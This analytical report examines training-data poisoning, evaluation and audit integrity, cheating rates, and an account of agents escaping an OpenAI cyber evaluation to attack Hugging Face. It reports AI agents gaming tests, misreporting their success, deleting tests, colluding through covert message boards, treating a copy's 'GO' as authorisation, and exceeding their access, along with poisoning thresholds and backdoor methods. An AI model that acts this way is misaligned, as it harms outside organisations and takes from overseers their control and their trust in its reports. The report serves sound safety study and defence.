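A campaign to make models generally worse faces different arithmetic. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted data so that their models malfunction. For this kind of sabotage, the share of bad data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models on clean and partly corrupted text and measured how much worse the second model predicted clean text. If ε is the corrupted share of the training data, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

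Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a are numbers fitted to the results. A fixed quantity of corrupted text is a smaller share of a larger corpus, so on this formula it does less damage there. Both C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training, which makes it hard to predict the damage to a frontier model from small ones.

### Do the results extend to frontier models?

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than today's frontier models. The experiment therefore does not prove that 250 documents could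 teach a frontier model to steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later filled part of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and poisoned only the pre-training data. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour, a harmful command, survived all the later training.

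When poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the prompts that contained the more effective of two cues. The figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. With the other cue, even the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent. Without a cue, the models almost never issued the command. Their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models, so those scores alone would not have revealed the poisoning.

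But 0.1 per cent of this corpus was about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as had been enough to produce gibberish. With that number, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single run with the less effective cue. The two studies measured success differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that making a model take harmful actions requires far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish.

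The effect of model size is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues trained all three of their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so their result doesn't show what happens when developers increase both model size and training data, as frontier developers do. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after fine-tuning. They planted a preference for one company over a rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15 per cent. A general preference may fade more easily than a response to a specific cue, or the difference may come from the fine-tuning data. Neither study used a model close to frontier size.

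### What a very accurate filter would miss

Banerjee and Aarne use the result from Souly and colleagues to show how accurate a data filter would have to be. They assume an attack needs 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each to reach the model, or 287,500 tokens in total. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text lets through one poisoned token in a thousand, so it fails if the raw data contains 287.5 million of them.

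The calculation of corpus size assumes a model with 5 trillion weights, similar to public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. At 20 tokens per weight, the model would train on 100 trillion tokens.

| Poisoned text the filter catches | Poisoned tokens needed in the raw data | Share of a 100-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |

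The calculation assumes that the filter never removes harmless text, but real filters do. If a filter wrongly removed 0.1 per cent of the harmless text, it would discard 100 billion tokens, nearly 350 times as much as the poison it caught. People reviewing a sample of the removed text would mostly read harmless web pages. A stricter filter would worsen this ratio and could make the model less capable.

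The calculation also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document. Documents from one attacker may resemble each other, so a filter might catch almost all of them or almost none. The token count is also slightly low. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens per document, which would raise the threshold from 287.5 million tokens to 420 million, still a tiny share of the corpus.

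The most important assumption is that 250 documents would still be enough for a model with 5 trillion weights. Souly and colleagues tested a 22-fold range of sizes, and the imagined model is 385 times larger than the top of that range. If the attacker instead needed the same share of the data as in the model with 13 billion weights, poison would have to make up about 0.16 per cent of the raw corpus, or 160 billion tokens, for the filter to fail. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant across the tested range, which is evidence against such a steep rise but does not rule out a slower one.

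Commercial training also differs from the experiment in ways that could matter. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on nearly 190 tokens per weight, about nine times the ratio in the main experiment. Many developers also finish pre-training with a stage focused on high-quality text, and nobody knows how well poisoning works in that stage. A frontier developer could test poisoning under these conditions on its own models, but none has published such a test.

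Even on the calculation's assumptions, the filter is useful, because the attacker has to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 comments into a training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 web pages. A filter this good would raise that to about 190 million. The real number could be higher, because those comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the poisoned documents in the experiment. A campaign of that size would be expensive and hard to hide. The filter offers much less protection against an insider who can add documents after the filtering.

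### Is the data unchanged, and is it harmless?

Several of the defences that Banerjee and Aarne recommend show that nobody has altered the data since a particular moment. Write-once storage lets staff add files but not edit or delete them. The developer can also keep copies in separate places, hash them regularly and investigate any mismatch. If a public dataset lists web addresses, its makers can publish a hash of each page as they saw it, so later users can tell if the content has changed.

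These measures fall naturally to the security team, and they would have helped after the breaches at Mercor and Fireworks. A customer that had hashed each delivery could show that its copy had not changed since. But it could not tell from the hash whether someone had altered the data before delivery, and write-once storage also preserves pages that were already poisoned when they were stored.

Training data also changes for legitimate reasons. Staff remove duplicates, filter pages, rewrite some of them and mix sources together, and after each step the old hash no longer matches. If a log records the hash before and after every step, the code that ran and the person who started it, an auditor can check that approved steps account for every difference between the raw data and the final version. The log does not show that an approved step was wise, but if someone later finds a poisoned document,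 investigators can use the log to see which filter should have removed the document and which models trained on it.

Source records show where each item came from and when. Banerjee and Aarne want a stable address and a timestamp for web pages. They suggest that suppliers of purchased data provide an auditable chain of custody, but say the methods need more research. Reviewers can use such records to help judge whether data is harmless, for example by treating an anonymous forum with more suspicion than a medical textbook. The records are weak evidence about any single page, since a respectable site may publish a stranger's comment. They are most useful after an incident, when a developer needs to find everything that came from one supplier in a particular month.

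Staff can test a training data filter by planting examples they know to be malicious and checking whether the filter removes them. If it misses them, someone may have tampered with the filter or broken it by accident. Removing them shows that the filter still recognises those examples, but it may miss other kinds of poison, so a passed test doesn't show that the rest of the data is clean.

Screening is the only direct check on the data's content before training, so under the draft SL5 standard, outside data stays in a staging area until automated checks clear it. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which harmful data passed screening even when the screeners knew what to look for. They see more promise in a narrower search, in which the developer picks a catastrophic behaviour, such as writing insecure code on purpose, and looks for training examples that would teach it. Screening results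 also need to be stored with a hash of the data, because they apply only to the version screened.

After training, researchers can try to trace a behaviour back to the examples that caused it. This can provide direct evidence of whether the data was harmful, and could identify what to remove before retraining. But someone has to notice the behaviour first, which is unlikely if only a rare cue triggers the backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because that can stop a harmful command whatever cue prompted it.

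## Evaluations and audits, and how they can be corrupted

A developer cannot guarantee that its training data is clean, so it also has to look for problems in the trained model. The evidence passes through test files, software, graders and logs before anyone draws a conclusion. Researchers usually run these systems, and a security programme designed to protect the weights may not cover them.

### How a developer builds a case about behaviour

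Most of the evidence comes from evaluations of the model's outputs. Some of these tests, known as honeypots, offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. For example, a coding assistant might find a password it doesn't need for its task. Leaving the password alone in every run is some evidence of good behaviour, although the model may have recognised the test.

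Evaluators can also inspect the model's internal activity. A model produces large arrays of numbers as it works, and researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to concepts such as deception. If such a pattern is active while the model gives an innocent-looking answer, evaluators have a reason to investigate. Patterns match concepts only approximately, so an active pattern does not prove what the model is aiming at.

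An audit for hidden aims is more open-ended. The investigators may not know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. They question the model, study its internals and, if they have access to its training data, search that too.

The developer then combines the results in a risk report. Delaney and colleagues suggest organising these reports around means, motive and opportunity. For a model that might misbehave on its own initiative, tests of its abilities provide evidence about means. Honeypots, past cheating and internal inspection provide evidence about motive. The model's permissions, the monitoring around it and tests of the company's security provide evidence about opportunity. A report on a model's behaviour therefore depends partly on the security team's work.

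### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic committed to writing reports on sabotage risk when it released Claude Opus 4.5, because it expected later models to come close to its threshold for automating AI research, according to a company post quoted by NDTV. Sabotage here means harm that a model does with access it was given, such as by inserting security holes into important code or manipulating a government's decisions.

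Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, begins with three claims about the model:

- **Prior expectations.** Experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect dangerous aims. Researchers have also found it difficult to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models on purpose.
- **The alignment assessment.** Tests before release found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and only limited misalignment that depended on context. Anthropic also argues that training had not done much to spoil the tests, for instance by teaching the model to pass them without improving its behaviour elsewhere.
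- **The model's inability to undermine that assessment.** Anthropic points to the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and considers whether it could recognise tests and behave differently in them.

The sabotage chapter of the company's February 2026 risk report, which covers its models more broadly, follows the same structure.

Anthropic's sabotage risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report twice and recommends the first review, which covers the version it originally received (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. In the second review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk but considered several supporting claims weak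 without further experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

That last piece of evidence helps against frequent faults but not against a rarely triggered backdoor, and a developer does not have it when it first uses a new model internally.

The argument also depends on several assumptions about security:

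- The checkpoint that Anthropic assessed is the one it uses and sells.
- Nobody tampered with the training. Experience with earlier models reveals little about a model that someone has deliberately altered.
- The test material stayed out of the training data, or the company knows where it got in.
- Neither an employee nor the model could change the test software, the scores or the logs.
- No unrecorded copy of the model was running where monitoring could not see it.

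According to NDTV, Anthropic expects "behavioural backdoors produced by intentional data poisoning" to be especially difficult to catch. The alignment assessment therefore cannot make up for poor control of the training data.

### The evidence, link by link

The table shows the steps a test result passes through from the model to the public. Companies rarely publish who is responsible for each step, so the owners listed are typical.

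| Link | What tampering or error would do | Usual owner | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tested | Make the results describe a different model from the one in use | Training or release engineers | Comparing the hashes of the tested and served files |
| Tasks | Let the model learn the answers in advance, or leave out the cases it fails | Evaluation researchers and outside suppliers | Access logs, searches of the training data, and new tasks written after training |
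| Evaluation harness | Lower scores by breaking tools, or raise them by exposing answers | Evaluation engineers | Reviewed and hashed code, and trial runs with known results |
| Grader | Count bad runs as good, or good runs as bad | Evaluation researchers | People regrading a random sample, including planted cheats |
| Logs | Hide runs or change what happened in them | Infrastructure or security staff | Storage that evaluators cannot edit, and a count of runs started and recorded |
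| Published summary | Omit or soften unwelcome results | Safety and policy staff, with executives' approval | An outside reviewer who can read the underlying results |

Developers often test several versions of a model for good reasons. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic ran some evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview on "helpful only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, to measure raw ability. Those results don't show how often the released version refuses, so readers need to know which version produced each score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, notes where the final safety tests used the released version.

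Confusion about model versions can mislead people without any forgery. In April 2025, Meta took second place on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but it released a different version. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. If developers published a hash of the model file with each score, readers could at least tell which file was tested.

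Someone who can only read the test tasks can still spoil them. If an employee copies the questions and answers into the training data, the model's score will be too high, but an integrity check on the test will still pass. Evaluators therefore need to keep their tasks secret as well as unaltered. For this reason, the security company Gray Swan keeps the test items private in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests.

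Answers can also leak during a test. NIST searched records of past agent evaluations for what it calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the realistic setting. It found an example in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing real software bugs. People checked each successful case of cheating that NIST reported, but NIST warns that its search tool may have missed others.

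A broken test harness can produce a result that looks like a fact about the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, once misconfigured a cyber test so that nobody could solve it, which would have made a score of zero meaningless. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model kept trying, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cyber test and attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

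A harness therefore has to contain the model as well as test it, which makes it partly a security system. Other models inside the developer may also pose a danger. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to safety evaluation pipelines. An employee could also make a dangerous model look weaker by allowing it fewer attempts at each task. Requiring more than one person to authorise changes to the settings would make this harder. Rerunning an older model whose scores are well established would help show whether the harness had changed.

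A program can easily grade whether a model found a hidden string by comparing its answer with the right one, but it is harder to judge whether the model followed the rules. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that both human inspection and AI graders can be unreliable. It instead builds detectable shortcuts into a test of command-line tasks, so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. Evaluators could also use these tasks to check their graders, since they already know which runs contain cheating. However, the method covers only the shortcuts its designer built in.

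An AI grader has its own weights and prompt, and either can affect every score. Delaney and colleagues list corrupting such graders as one way a rogue employee or model could sabotage AI research. The developer needs to record the grader's version as well as that of the model under test. If both models come from the same training process, they may share a fault.

Logs let people check the grader's work later, but even complete logs help only if someone reads them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception, including five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident in it. The collection predates the more serious incidents of July 2026.

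Security records can reveal behaviour that test scores miss. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Developers also have to control who reads the logs, because other agents may copy what they find there. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing it.

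The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore seriously underestimate how often they will cheat as a team. Keeping rejected work in a log that only the evaluators can read would preserve the evidence without showing it to other agents.

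The published summary can contain innocent errors. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that the company corrected one benchmark score from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent a few days after publication. Omissions are harder to find, because readers have nothing to compare the summary with. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page report of August 2026, praises Anthropic for disclosing alarming information that it did not have to reveal, but that praise depends on the presumption that the company was not leaving out the worst.

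If an AI agent drafts an evaluation report, someone has to compare it with the original logs, because the agent may misrepresent the results. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

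### Three causes of a misleading result

Suppose the latest version of the coding assistant passes a security test that last week's version failed. The assistant may have improved, but the score would be the same if a person had altered the result, the model had gamed the test, or the test measured the wrong thing. Different people would have to investigate each of these three problems.

If an employee deleted failed evaluation runs or edited the grader, security staff have a good chance of finding out by comparing hashes, looking for missing approvals and checking who had access. These checks depend on someone having already protected the evaluation files, and they work less well if the employee was allowed to make the change.

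A model can game a test even when every file matches its approved version. For example, it might satisfy the grader without making its code secure. The evidence is in the record of what the model did, so evaluators have to read that record or have another model search it. Hashes help here mainly by showing that the record is genuine.

A test can measure the wrong thing even when nobody has tampered with it and the model has not cheated. For example, the grader might check for five common types of security hole when the assistant has begun to introduce a sixth. OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o failed this way because none measured flattery. Only a different test, or experience with users, will reveal the problem.

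The causes can also combine. An evaluator might notice that a model is exploiting a faulty grader and leave the fault unfixed because they want the high score. A developer that looks only for an intruder, or only for a misaligned model, would then miss part of the explanation.

### How often models cheat

AISI's July 2026 study is one of the clearest measurements of models cheating on tests. The institute defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In its cyber tasks, a model must find a hidden string in a simulated computer system. The tasks require hacking, but only of specified targets, and none of the prompts told the model to cheat.

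All five models that AISI tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat. They did so in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* also reported. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI infers that a developer's training methods, including its alignment training, make a substantial difference.

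An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and marked the attempts. AISI refined it to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may have missed some attempts, AISI describes its figures as lower bounds. If it missed a share *m* of the cheating runs and raised no false alarms, then

true rate = detected rate ÷ (1 − *m*)

If it missed a fifth of them, for example, the range would rise to about 9.8 to 17.6 per cent.

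These are rates of attempted cheating, but most readers of a capability score will care more about whether the attempts succeeded. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its reported results. That is reassuring, but it depends on reviewers having enough time, and AISI notes that pressure to test models quickly could make careful checking difficult. It also notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

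Asking the models was not a reliable substitute, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, though AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of two of the models. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

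Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, compares more models on more ordinary work. Its reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

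| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

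The tracker's main page gives the figures for GPT-6.2 and the two Gemini 4 models, and Faisal gives the others. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

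Combining these figures with AISI's would be a mistake because the models, tasks and definitions differ. A shortcut in an office task is not the same as an attack on an unauthorised target, and a low rate in one setting may not carry over to another. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The newer model may be better behaved, or the two tests may measure different things.

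AISI's September test also gave up some realism. Another model simulated the environment, so no action could cause real harm, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt without them. The result therefore applies to the model alone, whereas customers use it with its filters. A model might also behave differently if it noticed that the environment was simulated.

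### Searching for a planted aim

Evaluators test for cheating by looking for behaviour they can define in advance. To learn whether auditors can find an aim they haven't been told about, researchers plant one in a model and ask other people to look for it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, would score highly. They first gave it documents describing made-up faults in these graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of the faults. The model also exploited some faults left out of this second stage, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

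Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the aim. Their methods included inspecting the model's internal activity, questioning it in unusual ways and searching the training data. The fourth team could only use the model through an interface and did not find the aim.

The experiment is weaker evidence that auditors need access to the weights than is often assumed, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the faults. The restricted group had only one team, so luck or skill could also explain part of the difference in results.

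Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same model to investigate. The agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

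*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which the models do not admit to when asked directly. The auditing agent did best with tools that used other models to generate varied questions for the suspect model. Tools for inspecting the suspect model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well alone did not make the agent more successful. How easily the agent found a behaviour also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it.

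Access to the weights therefore does not guarantee that an audit will succeed, at least with current tools. Access to the training data has a stronger record, including in Lamerton and Roger's experiment with narrow secret loyalties, although their auditors did not inspect the models' internals.

| Experiment | What the auditors could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | Three of three teams found the aim |
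| Marks and colleagues | The model's answers only | The one team did not find it |
| Lamerton and Roger | The model's answers, with varying information about the loyalty | Low success |
| Lamerton and Roger | Training data | Reliably identified the poisoned examples |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Answers, with or without tools for inspecting internals | Best results from tools that generate varied questions |

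The success rates determine how much weight a developer can give to an audit that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such aims 13 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.8 per cent. If it finds them 42 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. The rate for a commercial model is unknown, because any hidden aim it had might be easier or harder to find than those researchers have planted.

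Auditors who search the training data also need to know that they have received all of it. An insider who had planted an aim in the model could delete the incriminating documents from the archive after training. The auditors could detect the deletion by comparing the archive with hashes recorded when training began, provided that the insider could not edit the hashes too.

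## When the model is the insider: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Tampering with test records or training archives requires access, and AI developers now give much of that access to their own models. A model working as an agent inside a developer may hold passwords, read internal code and learn how the company's systems connect. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May, but different people saw different signs, and nobody connected them in time.

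### The case for treating a model as an insider

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum about AI in the US government, argues from the official definition of an insider threat, which covers anyone who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition doesn't require intent, so it covers a careless employee as well as a spy.

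Models increasingly have insider access. The US military runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. Apollo Research argues that models could also do damage, citing experiments in which they sabotaged work, lied about their actions or tried to copy their own weights. It concedes that behaviour in a contrived test does not show what a model will do in real use.

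Most American rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so programmes based on them may not cover models. Apollo Research wants the government to adapt the measures it already uses for staff to models. The government would test each model in the circumstances where the model will work, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions. It would also define which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and set procedures for withdrawing access and reviewing the case.

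The argument applies at least as well to AI developers, whose models work on the code and computers that produce the next models. But the July incident suggests that Apollo Research goes too far when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people.

Employers screen staff for debts, grievances and foreign contacts because these help explain why people betray an organisation. None of them applies to a model. The agents in July were trying to pass a test. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant a model developing malicious goals of its own. Screening a model means testing its alignment and looking closely at its training. It also has to happen more often than the six-monthly checks RAND proposes for staff, because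 a model's inclinations can change between checkpoints.

**Deterrence.** An employee who attacks another company risks dismissal and prison, whereas an agent's run will end soon whatever it does. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that some agents recruited others that had nearly run out of computing budget to try experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. The nearest equivalent to punishment is penalising bad behaviour in training, which developers can do only when they notice it.

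Colleagues may report a human insider who tries to recruit them. But copies of a model share the same training, so an argument that persuades one may persuade hundreds. Wijk and colleagues, who work for METR and the research group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated without permission, of which about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined quickly.

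The rule that two people must approve a sensitive action offers little protection if the second approval comes from a copy of the model asking for it. In this incident, one agent paused because it recognised that harming outside infrastructure was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. The copies did not all behave alike, however, and some called the activity unethical and left.

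In other respects, a model is easier to control than an employee. Its developer can record everything it does, often including its written reasoning, and can rerun it in the same situation. The developer can also stop every copy at once, if it knows where they all are and someone is reading the records.

### What OpenAI saw, and when

The public account of these signals comes from OpenAI itself, which published a technical report on 26 August alongside a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to contain them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Roughly 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with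 reduced safeguards, according to a summary of the outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and began to reply, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say how the team classed what it saw.

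A security engineer would have seen that a boundary had failed, and an alignment researcher would have seen that training might be rewarding agents for crossing it. Together, they would have had good reason to stop the run and decide whether its checkpoints were still fit to use. OpenAI's later review found that training had rewarded some agents for using systems they were not supposed to access.

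In June, OpenAI agents also used an external German wiki as a message board, and its administrator began deleting the pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI now classes this as misalignment. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company delayed disclosing the incident while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it in June. If so, they would have had evidence that the behaviour was not confined to one faulty service.

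On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

This was probably the clearest missed opportunity, because the responders had the essential facts. OpenAI has not explained the responders' advice. Hacking may have looked normal to them in a hacking test. An evaluation researcher could have pointed out that each agent was supposed to work alone on an assigned target, so the results were already unreliable. A security engineer could have added that the agents were attacking real infrastructure. Either point would have justified a halt. The day before, unknown to the responders, agents had gained administrator rights over the service.

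Heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day, found an unauthorised user and signs of an administrator-level compromise, and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses.

These were sensible responses to a compromised server. But the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. The rebuild happened to erase the board, which was the most visible sign of coordination. Someone who had read all three sets of observations would have treated the outage as the latest result of a weeks-long pattern.

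On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on the rebuilt service. The fixes it lists were all to infrastructure, but the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Its agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had set up a new message board by that evening.

Rebuilding the service removed the intruders' accounts but could not change what the model had learned. In a joint review, staff would have asked for evidence about the model before the restart, such as results from a trial in a more tightly isolated environment with someone monitoring the model's reasoning.

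The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. That was a normal question to ask a supplier, but staff who knew that agents had twice attacked internal systems during evaluations might also have checked what the current tests were doing.

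On 19 July, the cybersecurity tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts. The same day, agents from a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the cybersecurity tool itself. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had seen an attacker take some of the same credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests and disclosed its role the following day. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", but also listed better alignment among the remedies.

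Twenty-two days passed between the June alert and the July one. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says "should". The signals look clearer in hindsight than they were, because readers see only the alerts that turned out to matter. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled in those weeks, so outsiders cannot judge how much these stood out.

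Another case at OpenAI went better. A model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in ways its evaluations had not captured. Because OpenAI had limited the model's internal use and was monitoring it, staff noticed the problem, paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the model before restoring access. The people who saw the behaviour were able to influence who used the model.

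### Containing the model by locking its weights

OpenAI also used weight security to stop internal use of the research model. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model's family had stopped and that the weights were locked down. On 29 July, they found another checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too.

The company moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. A complete inventory helps deter thieves, but the forgotten checkpoint shows that a developer also needs one to withdraw a model, because it must know where every copy is.

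### Separate lessons for security and alignment

OpenAI's technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. The security chapter treats the agents as a new class of attacker that can share discoveries, work without human direction and combine small weaknesses. OpenAI concludes that defences should have several independent layers instead of relying on any single control, and that its own models should test those layers continuously. Most of this would also apply if the agents had belonged to a criminal group.

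The alignment chapter explains why OpenAI's agents attacked. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents with a larger computing budget for reasoning were more likely to join the board. Training had also encouraged the behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Their unauthorised messages did not become much more common, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

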